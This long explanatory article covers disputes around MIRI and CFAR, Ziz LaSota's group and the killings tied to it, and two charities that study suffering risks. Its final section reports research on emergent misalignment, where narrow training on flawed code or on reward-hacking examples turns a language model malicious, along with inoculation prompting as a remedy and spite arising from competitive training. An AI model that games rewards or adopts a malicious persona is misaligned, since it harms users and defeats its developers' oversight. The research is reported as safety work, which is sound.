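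Several facts in Taylor's rebuttal count against Alexander's first version. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. Two other people who had spoken with him and become psychotic denied that he was the main cause, and one of them said he had scolded her for taking drugs too casually. After Taylor's breakdown, Vassar wrote to a friend, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." Taylor believed, but was not certain, that Vassar had also taken part in the discussion that led her friends to get her into hospital. She had also heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without talking much to Vassar or LaSota.

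She also disclosed that while she was ill, Vassar suggested a medicine to help her sleep, and it made the psychosis worse. She thought his suggestion was a reasonable guess, but that he might have foreseen the effect if he had considered it more carefully. She admitted that Vassar was her friend and that she did not want people to single him out, and said this had probably made her write more like a lawyer. She guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, but called this guess highly uncertain.

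Even if most of the people who became ill knew Vassar, that would not show that he made them ill. People who were already unhappy at MIRI had good reason to seek out its best-known critic. Taylor said she had noticed harmful behaviour around her before she talked to him about it, and was relieved when he took her seriously. Another commenter had seen Vassar help in a fair number of similar crises that ended well. Few people hear about those, while anyone who regularly tries to help people in crisis will eventually be linked to a disaster. But Vassar could have comforted people and still made their suspicions worse, so none of this rules out Alexander's theory.

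Taylor found it ironic that some of the people who had mocked Leverage's staff for believing that harmful mental objects could spread from person to person now thought that talking with Vassar could drive someone mad, even at second hand. She argued to Alexander that if people have little hidden influence on one another's minds, the case against Vassar is very weak, but if they have a lot, Leverage was studying something real, however badly.

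Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He generally wanted to trust adults to judge whom to listen to, but thought abusive relationships and cults were exceptions. Another participant suggested that perhaps one person in ten thousand has an unusually strong influence on others, so it could make sense to worry about Vassar and hardly anyone else. Taylor answered that it would then be important to find out how that person does it.

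The same doubt applies to Taylor's own explanation, because if a few conversations with Vassar could not have made her psychotic, neither could a few remarks by Soares. Her best reply is that she blames a job and a social life that surrounded her for two years, which is a more ordinary kind of influence than Alexander was describing. Employers often affect their employees' mental health without any mind control.

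Taylor and Alexander also disagreed about what would have helped. Taylor thought Leverage had dealt with strange experiences better than MIRI's circle had, because people there could discuss them fairly openly without worrying about being called crazy. As far as she knew, nobody at Leverage had ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Alexander thought that psychosis is usually a medical emergency and that treating it as a form of discovery is dangerous. Curzi's months of terror at Leverage suggest that open discussion can make such fears worse when everyone involved shares them. Taylor probably needed a calm listener from outside her circle, and she later advised others to find friends outside their social scene.

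### Colleagues who saw something different

Taylor often wrote about MIRI and CFAR together, and several readers objected. Someone who had worked at both said their cultures were extremely different. Soares's conduct as a manager at MIRI is therefore not evidence of how CFAR treated its staff.

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* refers readers to a pseudonymous comment and its replies for more on CFAR. The commenter described frequent debugging and pressure to accept Salamon's judgement, and said that staff came to look down on outsiders and grow distant from their families. A former staff member, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, found this account partly surprising and partly believable.

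This person had grown closer to friends and family outside the community while working there. They had rarely taken part in debugging with junior colleagues, and the claim that CFAR's leaders often used psychedelics did not match their experience. But they remembered compulsory sessions of "circling", a group exercise meant to encourage emotional openness, and agreed that these could leave staff exposed to leaders who might not have their interests at heart. They boycotted the sessions for several months, until CFAR insisted that attendance was part of the job.

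Because this person mostly had a better experience, their agreement on that point is stronger evidence. Another commenter suggested that honest colleagues can end up with such different memories because people sometimes avoid doing things in front of anyone they expect to disapprove, but did not know whether this had happened at CFAR. The former staff member replied that it had happened with Brent Dill, who had never seriously misbehaved in front of them, and that people who had seen him do so assumed the staff member already knew.

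Taylor liked MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016, but thought that things went wrong in 2017 and had not recovered by the time she wrote. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the LessWrong discussion of her second post, one participant also felt that MIRI had changed substantially around 2017 and lost something important, but disagreed with much of what she said, including her view that AI was probably a long way off. Colleagues who worked there in different years could therefore describe it differently and all be right.

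### What Salamon and Soares admitted

In a comment on Taylor's first post, Salamon wrote that CFAR had been far from a "straight-forward, sincere attempt to increase rationality". She said she had not stated things she believed to be false, but had chosen what to say in a more manipulative way than she let on. She had also withheld information to gain more control over people and over CFAR's plans. She thought others went along with this partly because they hoped she was doing something good, partly because it was easier, and partly because the work made them all feel important.

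Salamon's confession is some of the best evidence that a sense of mission helped leaders near the rationalist community control others, because people seldom invent confessions that make them look worse. But it covers only how she ran CFAR, and she did not say that she had used s-risks to frighten anyone.

Salamon disputed some of Taylor's other claims. Taylor had asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. Salamon replied that some people did have this plan, but that CFAR usually accepted people who did not want to change.

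Taylor also recalled Salamon objecting that Vassar was making someone at MIRI "downvote Eliezer in his head". She took this to mean that people would lose motivation if they did not agree on who their leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was giving people reasons to think less of Yudkowsky but none to think more of him. Taylor maintained that it had not sounded that way at the time. If Taylor's version is correct, Salamon was treating doubt about a leader as a practical problem, even though doubt is one of the main ways a group discovers that its leader is wrong.

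Soares admitted a mistake that bears on whether people could rely on MIRI's leaders. He had written on MIRI's blog that he was excited about OpenAI, then a new AI laboratory, although he was privately worried that it would do a lot of damage. When Taylor told him in 2017 that this was misleading, he answered that it was not a lie, because "excited" can describe how strong a feeling is without implying that it is happy.

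In 2021 he credited Taylor with noticing the problem early. He said he had been wrong to publish anything on MIRI's blog with "less than full candor", and that he now meant to speak frankly as himself instead of politely on behalf of MIRI. He expected to slip occasionally, for example if a journalist cornered him. The old practice had made the black hole worse, because people who could not see the research had to rely on what they were told by MIRI's leaders, who were sometimes being diplomatic.

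He was less apologetic about how he had managed Taylor. He had known she felt pressure to share his views, and he remembered telling her at least twice that she was free to disagree. He accepted that his efforts had failed and asked for advice on doing better, but did not consider his conduct a mistake. He used to talk about AI destroying the galaxy because he disliked the pressure to use tamer examples, such as a robot that breaks a lamp while vacuuming. He said he now had a new reason to be careful, because he thought vivid talk of disaster might trigger psychosis in people already vulnerable to it.

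Taylor welcomed this openness as progress. By December 2021 she and her friends were talking to Salamon more often, and Salamon had told them about past problems and how she planned to do things differently. Taylor was not yet convinced that Salamon was willing and able to fix the community by herself.

MIRI's later shift from research to public campaigning has removed much of what Taylor objected to, because campaigners have to give their reasons in public, where anyone can challenge them. MIRI gave pessimism about the research, rather than harm to its staff from secrecy, as its reason for the change. Its researchers no longer need to wonder whether a blog post about the danger of AI will help destroy the world, since publishing such warnings is now a large part of MIRI's work. But MIRI still tells people that everyone may soon die, which could weigh as heavily on a conscientious employee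 as anything Taylor had to keep secret.

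## Ziz LaSota and the group called the Zizians

Ziz LaSota is a blogger who moved to the Bay Area to help save the world from AI and came to believe that MIRI and CFAR were corrupt. Since 2022, six people have died in violence that police connect with her circle. Outsiders call its members the Zizians, a name that an anonymous critic invented and the members reject. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, and no court had convicted anyone of them by December 2026.

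LaSota was unusually literal in applying the arguments about friendly AI and vast future suffering to her own life, and some people who knew the group think its beliefs led to the deaths. The fullest account of her early ideas is her essay *Net Negative*, about CFAR's Workshop on AI Safety Strategy in 2016. Participants could repeat what was said there but not who said it, so she calls the people she talked to Person A (a senior figure), Person B and Person C.

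LaSota wrote the essay from what she called "old frayed" memories, and by then she regarded Person A as an enemy. The essay does not include Person A's version. It is therefore good evidence of how LaSota reasoned, but weak evidence of what anyone else said or meant.

### Hell across the stars

LaSota was a vegan before she was a rationalist. She says that Brian Tomasik, an essayist who helped start the study of s-risks, introduced her to LessWrong, and that her first concern about superintelligent AI was how to make it good for all sentient beings. She called people who eat meat "flesh-eating monsters" and thought they had already made Earth a hell for animals. She feared that if such people controlled the future, they might "build hell across the stars". She did not think better technology would be enough to prevent this, because she expected people who were indifferent to suffering to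 create a great deal of it even if nobody needed to farm animals any more.

Around 2012, LaSota considered whether to side with negative utilitarians or with humanity. She saw negative utilitarians as people who would destroy the world to stop it from becoming a hell for nearly everyone in it, and in some ways she found their values closer to her own than most people's. But she sided with humanity and began donating to MIRI. She says she was never a negative utilitarian, because she cared about good things as well as suffering. She thought Tomasik did not care about good things, but still considered his influence good, mainly because he told negative utilitarians not to destroy the world.

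By her own account, the fear of astronomical suffering did not lead her to want everyone dead. Her belief that the decision was hers to make is more worrying. She told Person B that she had found a wheel that could partly steer the world, and that she would not leave it unattended, however unqualified she was, because she trusted her own judgement more than chance. After deciding this, she made rough estimates, found that they were "not at all close", and stopped feeling uncertain.

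Someone at the workshop raised the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when many people can each take a drastic step alone. Suppose that a thousand people could take it, that it would be a mistake, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Someone will probably take the step even though nearly everyone judges correctly. People in this position can guard against this by checking with the others before they act. LaSota accepted the problem in general but thought it hardly applied to her, because nobody else had both her information and her values. The other person replied that her values might be the mistake. If destroying the world takes far fewer people than saving it, one person with the wrong values could be enough to destroy it.

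She answered that if her values really favoured destroying the world before it became hell, then its destruction would be good, so she had better work out what they favoured. She added that she had already decided to try to save the world. Her reply does not answer the objection, because she assumes that whatever values she ended up with would be right.

### A verdict on a person

According to LaSota, the lectures included a claim that most people who try to do something about AI will probably do more harm than good. She thought this was a strange belief for an organisation recruiting such people, and it frightened her. She had heard that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once tried to persuade MIRI to change its approach and then pursued his own. She thought he had very likely made things worse, and she recognised her own determination in his.

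One of LaSota's own plans already seemed to confirm the fear. She had been investigating a legally doubtful business that might earn a lot of money for AI safety, but she dropped the idea after Person A told her that a scandal would make the whole field lose its legitimacy. She then asked whether Person A expected her to be net negative, and Person A said yes. LaSota slept for most of the rest of the day.

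When she woke, she proposed a test. Person A and two other people she considered qualified would judge her. If at least two of the three thought she would be net negative, she would leave effective altruism and the rationalist community forever. She would move to another city, change her name, tell people she had burned out, and stop trying to improve the world in any unusual way. She would also avoid reading what the community wrote, in case it drew her back. She also thought about suicide if the verdict went against her.

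She took the idea from the last judge in Yudkowsky's plan for friendly AI, the person who can veto the future an AI proposes. She treated herself as a powerful system whose goals might contain an error it could not detect. In return, she wanted the judges to spend at least one full day evaluating her. She imagined there were many determined people like her and the judges would need time for all of them, so she did not ask for a week.

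It is admirable to ask whether one's work does more harm than good, and to want someone else to check. But "net negative" is a strange judgment to make about a person. It covers everything they will ever do, including effects that nobody will observe, so they can't disprove it by behaving well. It also depends heavily on unlikely outcomes. Person A eventually said that LaSota would most likely do a little good, but that the worst possible outcomes outweighed this. LaSota thought nearly all the value of her life lay in the best possible outcomes.

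Suppose that someone has a 98 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good, a 1 per cent chance of doing 300 units, and a 1 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm. Their expected effect is:

0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 300 − 0.01 × 500 = −1.02

If the best outcome is worth 500 units instead of 300, the total becomes +0.98. Two people could agree on how the person's life will almost certainly go and still disagree about whether that person should give up their career, because they make different guesses about the value of an outcome that has a 1 per cent chance.

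LaSota asked what sort of disaster Person A had in mind. As she remembers it, Person A was afraid that LaSota would cause a large scandal and hurt the rationalist community. The question had been about the fate of the universe, and now it was partly about the community's reputation. The two might be closely connected if MIRI and CFAR really were humanity's best hope. But on that assumption, anyone who might embarrass the organisations is a danger to the world, including someone who has noticed real misconduct.

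In her account, the three judges never met. Person A preferred to talk to her first and look for ways to make her less dangerous. After a session of circling, an exercise in emotional openness that CFAR used with its staff, LaSota mentioned that she had believed another participant who said they cared about her. Person A was delighted, and said LaSota would probably not be net negative if she took a long course of circling. A shorter course was also acceptable. If LaSota remembers this correctly, Person A reversed within days, and on very little evidence, a verdict that might have sent her into exile for life.

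### What the stakes made her accept

LaSota says that during these conversations Person A asked intrusive questions about her sexuality and gender. LaSota, who is transgender, thought some of the questions were based on a theory that treated her as a deluded man. Person A also asked how she would win a fight to the death between them, and what she would do afterwards. LaSota was very uncomfortable, and part of her thought Person A was misusing the role of judge. She answered anyway because she was weighing her privacy against a possible effect on the fate of the world.

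She had asked for a judge because she could not be sure that her own mind was reliable. If she stopped cooperating whenever a question seemed wrong to her, she would be relying on the same mind she had asked the judge to check. She therefore decided that her objections should not count. Anyone who accepts this argument can no longer treat their own objections as evidence that the judge is behaving badly.

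Yudkowsky's last judge, who can only accept or reject a result, has much less power than Person A had. LaSota saw why a judge's power should be limited, since she thought an outsider's first few corrections would probably improve her plans but further changes were more likely to make them worse. Yet the questioning continued between classes and in the evenings for the rest of the workshop, and nobody had agreed what it could cover.

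LaSota applied the same comparison to much smaller choices. When Person A wanted to leave a bench because the sun was too hot, LaSota squeezed into a bush to make room in the shade, because she thought their conversation might affect the universe. She also told Person A about a morning when she found four ants in the bath. She thought they might have feelings, but moving them might have made her late for work, and going to work unwashed might have harmed her ability to help the world. She killed them, and made herself imagine being crushed as she did it. She considered the ants' interests much more seriously than most people would, but let a remote effect on the future override them.

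LaSota chose at least one of these sacrifices herself. She had decided not to transition because she planned to found a company and give away the profits, and she expected investors to discriminate against her. The decision made her miserable, but when Person A suggested that she take a year or so off and transition, she refused. LaSota had also proposed the test herself, on terms that most people would find alarming. Hearing someone describe how she once weighed up the destruction of the world is some reason to ask her about violence.

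If the essay is accurate, though, Person A badly abused a frightened woman's trust. Person A did not need to threaten her. As in Jessica Taylor's case, much of the pressure came from conclusions LaSota had drawn from the ideas around her, and secrecy made it harder for anyone to help. She told two friends and a member of CFAR's staff that she was suffering because of "basilisks", meaning ideas that harm those who think about them. She would not tell them what the ideas were, because she thought spreading them might do more harm than good.

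LaSota refused to swear an oath that would limit what she could do, and said she would follow her own values if they turned out to differ from Person A's. When Person A asked what would happen if they tried to get her out of the community anyway, she replied that this would be a betrayal and that she would retaliate in public. She thought that good people would always lose if they always surrendered, so they needed some way to deter attacks.

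### The break with MIRI and CFAR

In 2017 LaSota and some friends tried to escape the high rents of the Bay Area by living on boats. They called the project the Rationalist Fleet, and bought an old tugboat and sailed it down from Alaska. Over the next two years her relations with MIRI and CFAR collapsed. CFAR's staff became worried about her beliefs and behaviour and stopped inviting her to events.

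One of her complaints was that friendly AI, as MIRI understood it, put humans first. In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, only humans have a vote. LaSota asked Person A to imagine a planet where everyone else cared about an alien property unrelated to the ability to feel. An AI that followed that planet's wishes might wipe out every sentient being to make room for things that felt nothing. She asked what Person A would do if they happened to have the property, so that they and their colleagues would be safe. Person A said they would begin to value the property to some extent if others came to value what Person A valued in return.

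LaSota found this appalling because animals cannot take part in the trade. Her complaint is serious, and people with no connection to her have made it too. Supporters of Yudkowsky's plan can reply that wiser humans would care about animals. That may be true, but Tomasik warned that people can know about suffering and do nothing to stop it.

Her response to the disagreement was more dangerous than the complaint. She was afraid that she would absorb other people's values if she thought of rationalists as her friends. She thought it was safer to see herself as a villain in order to resist social pressure, and she considered the willingness to betray one's own society an underrated virtue. She had reason to worry about conformity, but someone who keeps her distance from everyone who disagrees with her will also hear fewer good objections.

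LaSota also said that MIRI and CFAR discriminated against transgender women, and that MIRI had used donors' money to buy the silence of a former employee who accused its leaders of serious misconduct. *Net Negative* gives little support for the second claim. At the workshop, Person A had asked what she would do if a rumour of this kind were true, and she later decided from their tone of voice that the question had been a confession. She wrote that several people had since confirmed the story to her. But when a reader asked for the basic facts, she replied that the accounts conflicted and came from people who were untrustworthy to varying degrees.

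LaSota reproduced the objections of a critic, who pointed out that Person A would have been very foolish to confess to someone they already expected to cause a scandal. The critic thought it would have made more sense to test her with a rumour that was harmless because it was false. LaSota answered that Person A was not acting rationally and had enjoyed having power over her. This may explain why her evidence is weak, but it does not make it any stronger.

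In November 2019, LaSota and three others protested outside a CFAR event at a retreat centre in Occidental, California. At least two of them wore masks and robes, and some attendees felt threatened. A group of children was staying at the centre, and police wrongly believed the protesters had guns. Police arrested all four, then sent a SWAT team to evacuate the centre because they mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of making a false report and sued the county over how officers had treated them, but a court dismissed the suit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges arising from the protest. Soon after the arrests, the anonymous critic published the warning that gave the Zizians their name, and reconciliation became very unlikely.

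### Good and evil hemispheres

LaSota developed a theory that the two hemispheres of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting values, and that each may be good or evil. In *Net Negative* she describes Yudkowsky as "single good", and in a comment on the essay she mentions "double goods". The hemispheres do differ in some functions, but neuroscientists have found nothing like two moral characters that someone could identify by talking to a person.

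LaSota and her friends also tried to let one hemisphere of the brain sleep while the other stayed awake, as dolphins do. They probably lost sleep as a result. In 2018 a member of the circle died by suicide, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota replied that the person had not done it correctly.

Anyone who accepted the theory could see an opponent as evil rather than mistaken. LaSota wrote in one comment that she had "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world". She asked who would argue that she was wrong about herself. People who admitted to being less than purely good might lie for evil ends, so she saw no reason to believe them. She considered two people who she thought had made similar claims to goodness, and found neither convincing. By this test, almost nobody who told her she was wrong would be worth listening to.

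LaSota had once offered to let three other people decide whether she should give up her life's work, but a few years later she had a theory that ruled out nearly everyone as a judge in advance. This change is stronger evidence for the critics of rationalist thinking than her quarrel with MIRI, because many people fall out with institutions and some of them are right.

### Never giving way to a threat

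LaSota's answer to blackmail came from timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that people should choose as if their choice also determined what anyone predicting them will expect. At the 2016 workshop she still doubted that the theory applied between humans, but her later comments use it constantly.

LaSota retold a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him. She took the lesson to be that a person who adjusts to every threat lets others control them through their predictions. She argued that there must be something you will do however hard the universe "screams" that it isn't working, so you should choose your principles in advance and be ready to die for them. She compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. She also said she would do the right thing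 even if the punishment was to suffer for eternity. Roko's basilisk could not coerce somebody who truly felt this way.

Brennan summarises the group's version of the theory as a rule that you should always escalate when someone threatens you, which means doing some harm in return. That goes much further than Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail, which only means refusing to give in.

A policy of escalation can make sense if it puts off enough people. Suppose that giving in to a demand costs 10 and fighting costs 1,000. If a known policy of always fighting deters a proportion *d* of the people who would otherwise make the demand, the average cost of the policy is:

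1,000 × (1 − *d*)

This is less than 10 only if *d* is above 0.99. A landlord or police officer who has never heard of the policy cannot take it into account, so for them *d* is 0, and the loss under the policy is a hundred times the loss from giving in. The policy can also start unintended fights, because people who expect betrayal will see threats where there are none.

Many demands are not blackmail. Unlike a blackmailer, a landlord who sues for unpaid rent can recover money or property even if the tenant refuses to cooperate, so a tenant's reputation for stubbornness doesn't remove the reason to sue. Someone who treats a lawsuit or an arrest as extortion is misapplying the theory, and escalating in such cases can get people killed.

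### Six deaths

When the group could no longer maintain the tugboat, several members moved into trailers and converted trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent. Lind sued, and began carrying a pistol after one of them allegedly threatened him with a knife. LaSota seemed to have drowned in a boating accident in August 2022, but she was still alive.

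Lind said that on 15 November 2022 a group of tenants lured him out to fix a leak and then stabbed him many times, leaving a sword through his body and blinding him in one eye. He shot two of them. One of them, Emma Borhanian, who had been at the 2019 protest, died. Lind survived and was expected to be an important witness against the others.

Six weeks later someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year. In January 2023 police looking for the weapon found LaSota in a Philadelphia hotel room and arrested her. A court released her, and she stopped appearing for her hearings that December.

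On 17 January 2025, before Lind could testify, someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Three days later, Border Patrol agents stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt on a motorway in Coventry, Vermont. Federal agents had been watching the two after a hotel worker reported that they had a gun and were wearing tactical clothing. Bauckholt and agent David Maland died in the shooting that followed, and Youngblut was wounded.

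| Date and place | Deaths | Charges over the deaths | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian | Two of Lind's alleged attackers face murder charges, on the theory that the attack caused him to shoot | Trial due in January 2027 |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights | Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko faces two counts of first-degree murder | Charged in June 2026, awaiting trial |
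| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge | No trial by February 2026 |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry | David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut faces a charge of murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; pretrial hearing in September 2026 |

Prosecutors allege that Youngblut fired first, and they are seeking the death penalty. An agent shot Bauckholt, and nobody has been charged with murdering her. The September 2026 hearing, the first in the case for more than a year, was about what evidence each side must hand over.

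Prosecutors waited more than three years to charge Michelle Zajko. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not believe she acted alone. She also faces a federal charge of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont, and prosecutors say she supplied the guns that Youngblut and Bauckholt carried.

### The cases in Maryland

On 16 February 2025, police in Frostburg, Maryland, arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner found them living in trucks on his property. The state charged them with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states in February 2026, and none of their cases had gone to trial.

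All three defendants in Maryland wanted to fight the charges together. The Associated Press's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes a hearing in January at which each of them denied needing protection from the others. On her way into the hearing, LaSota accused prosecutors of pressing them to commit perjury by accepting plea deals. The judge let them prepare their defence together. The trial was due to begin in February but was postponed to June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer.

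The only federal charge against LaSota is possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive. *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026), published by The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces part of a ruling by Judge James Bredar, which lists a .50 calibre rifle, a 9 mm handgun and about 470 rounds of ammunition. The government says she was a fugitive because she had missed hearings in California and Pennsylvania. LaSota has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 15 years in prison. Her lawyers argued that the law against fugitives having guns violates the constitutional right to bear arms. In March 2026 Bredar rejected their claim that the law is invalid in every case, reasoning that American legislatures have long been able to disarm groups they consider dangerous.

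A week later, one of her lawyers told Bredar that she might not be mentally competent to stand trial. LaSota objected that the lawyer had recently told the court the opposite. Bredar ordered an evaluation, which delayed the case for months. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 he agreed to let her represent herself. Only a competent defendant can give up a lawyer, so the decision implies that Bredar now considers her fit for trial.

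Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, adds that Bredar warned LaSota several times that she was making a mistake. Ngo is openly hostile to the group, but his report contains some useful details of the court proceedings. He writes that Maryland suspended its own case against LaSota in August 2026 and has also suspended its case against Blank, who had been free on bond since February. In October, LaSota's lawyer, whom she has since dismissed, asked the court to release her because she had already spent about 20 months in custody and would probably be sentenced to 15 to 21 months if convicted. LaSota also still faces a charge in Pennsylvania of obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents.

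### Whether belief caused the violence

Brennan argues that belief caused the violence. The people Brennan interviewed were sure of this, and Brennan's own experience of the group supported it. Members had argued seriously for their unusual decision theory for years before anyone was hurt, so they did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. Brennan also thinks that several of them became violent although nobody had had a chance to control them. The main example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, it was not because LaSota had deprived him of sleep or cut him off from his friends.

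But people other than LaSota could also have influenced Snyder. He and Youngblut appear to have applied for a marriage licence together, so he probably had a close personal tie to someone in the group. He might have acted out of loyalty to her or to her friends. After his arrest he dictated a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he called himself a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it. The letter suggests that rationalist ideas mattered a great deal to Snyder, but not that they made him kill anyone.

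Most of the deaths could also be explained without decision theory. The attack in 2022 followed a bitter dispute over rent, in which both sides had armed themselves. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to stop him from testifying, which is a common motive for killing a witness. People sometimes shoot at officers to avoid arrest. Zajko and LaSota had become close partly through their grief over Borhanian, and grief can make people want revenge. Nobody has publicly established why the Zajkos were killed.

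These motives do not rule out Brennan's explanation, since very few tenants who fall behind on rent attack their landlord. A rule of never giving way could turn an ordinary quarrel into a fatal one. The explanation would be much more convincing if one of the people responsible had said at the time that they were following the rule. Such evidence may come out at the trials. Until then, anyone who explains the killings by the defendants' beliefs is assuming that the defendants were responsible for them.

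Brennan thinks that isolation and lack of sleep both made the group's reasoning worse. Friends of Bauckholt and Youngblut say that the two broke off all contact with them in the year or so before the shooting. Scholars usually blame conditions like isolation and lack of sleep for abuse, but in this group the conditions may themselves have come from the beliefs. LaSota had a theory about why other people's values were dangerous, and another about why a person should try to sleep with half of their brain.

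Members' isolation may also have come first and led them to accept the group's theories. Many members were transgender, and Brennan notes that transgender people often lose the support of their families and have trouble finding friends who accept them. A CFAR employee alleged that LaSota sought out transgender women who were isolated and vulnerable. Someone who depends on a small group for company and a place to live has a strong reason to adopt its theories. To find out whether the isolation or the beliefs came first, researchers would need to talk to former members.

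In 2025 there seemed to be no such people, so Brennan called any account of the group's inner workings speculative. In 2026 the protester who had pleaded no contest told an interviewer that she had broken off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind. Her account may help with the early years, but she was not there for the deaths.

The defendants reject this account. In the Associated Press's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026), LaSota's lawyers say that she "denies any and all allegations that she and her friends have formed a cult". Zajko claims that the authorities murdered Bauckholt and framed Youngblut. People facing long sentences have an interest in making such claims, and Zajko offers no public proof. But prosecutors and former friends also have reasons to describe a loose set of people as a single organisation with a leader. If there was no organisation,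 each killing needs a separate explanation.

Even if Brennan is right, the belief that led to the violence was probably the rule about threats. Thousands of people have read about timeless decision theory on LessWrong without hurting anyone, so the original theory does not explain the violence by itself. The fear of a universe full of suffering is an even weaker explanation. The victims included a landlord, a couple of retirement age and a border guard, none of whom had any influence over AI, and no public evidence suggests that anyone killed them to prevent suffering in the distant future. That fear may have contributed indirectly by persuading LaSota that almost nobody else could be trusted to protect sentient life and that no personal sacrifice was too great. Someone who believes this will find it very hard to back down, even in a dispute over rent.

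## Research organisations that work on suffering risks

Two small charities treat s-risks as their main concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly the Foundational Research Institute, is a registered charity with audited accounts. It works from London and mostly studies advanced AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) studies the ethics of suffering and ways to avoid the worst futures. CLR's *Team* page lists the essayist Brian Tomasik as an adviser. According to LaSota, he also introduced her to LessWrong.

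### Staff, money and funders

According to the Center on Long-term Risk's *Transparency* page, CLR began in July 2013. Volunteers did all the work at first, and in 2014 it spent only $28,422. It grew up as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that stopped operating in 2025, and moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The regulator for England and Wales gives its recent finances in the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk* entry:

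| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m |

The Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) spent about £857,000 on staff and £602,000 on rent and maintenance in 2024, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). It gave up its office lease at the end of that year. The Charity Commission lists 17 employees for 2024, five of whom received between £60,000 and £80,000. In November 2026 CLR's website listed nine staff, six of them researchers, though the two totals may not count people in the same way. The executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August.

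Over nine-tenths of CLR's donated income in 2024 came from grants. Its funders include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both CLR and Macroscopic, and was a CLR trustee in 2024. CLR has also advised Macroscopic on its grants. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but they make a funder's support weaker evidence that outsiders think the work is good.

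CRS is much smaller. In an appeal for donations, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) said it had a team of seven and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026, up from around $125,000 a year. When a reader asked how seven people could cost so little, one of the founders answered that many worked part-time, that pay was moderate and that he did not need a regular salary. CRS says that individual donors supplied all of its money in 2022 and that salaries made up about 96 per cent of its spending. Its *Transparency* page links to an anonymous feedback form, and CLR has a formal policy on bullying and harassment. These give people a way to complain, but they don't prove that either organisation treats its staff well.

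Newcomers usually get to know CLR through courses and internships. Twenty-three people took a six-week online reading and discussion course in early 2024. Each summer, research fellows work on a project under a supervisor, with ten fellows in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026.

### Malicious characters in language models

CLR's experiments concern AI "personas", the characters that a language model seems to adopt when it answers. Its staff worked with others on the first paper about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained in one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. The researchers gave a model extra training on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that a malicious character would be more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so the training pushes the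 model towards that character as a whole.

The Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports two later findings. Training on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at the task, can have the same effect, and so can training on examples that contain nothing misaligned. Developers therefore cannot rely on removing bad examples from the data to prevent it.

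CLR considers malicious personas especially worrying because an AI with such a character might cause suffering on purpose. OpenAI once accidentally trained GPT-2 to write the worst text it could because a bug had reversed the model's goal, but emergent misalignment can happen without a bug. However, a chatbot that makes cruel remarks is very different from an AI that would keep a cruel purpose through years of planning, and nobody knows whether the first kind of failure would lead to the second.

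CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write code with security flaws". Because the instruction requests flawed code, producing it is weaker evidence of a malicious character, and the training changes the model's character less. Developers remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. CLR reports that the method can prevent emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic found it effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that results from it. It works best when developers know which fault to guard against, since they have to describe it in the instruction.

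Another project asks whether competitive training could make an AI spiteful, so that it values an opponent's loss for its own sake. In a constant-sum game, the players' winnings always add up to the same total *c*, and one can gain only what the other loses. If the AI wins *u*, its opponent wins *c* − *u*. An AI that puts a weight *s* on its opponent's losses will try to maximise:

*u* − *s*(*c* − *u*) = (1 + *s*)*u* − *sc*

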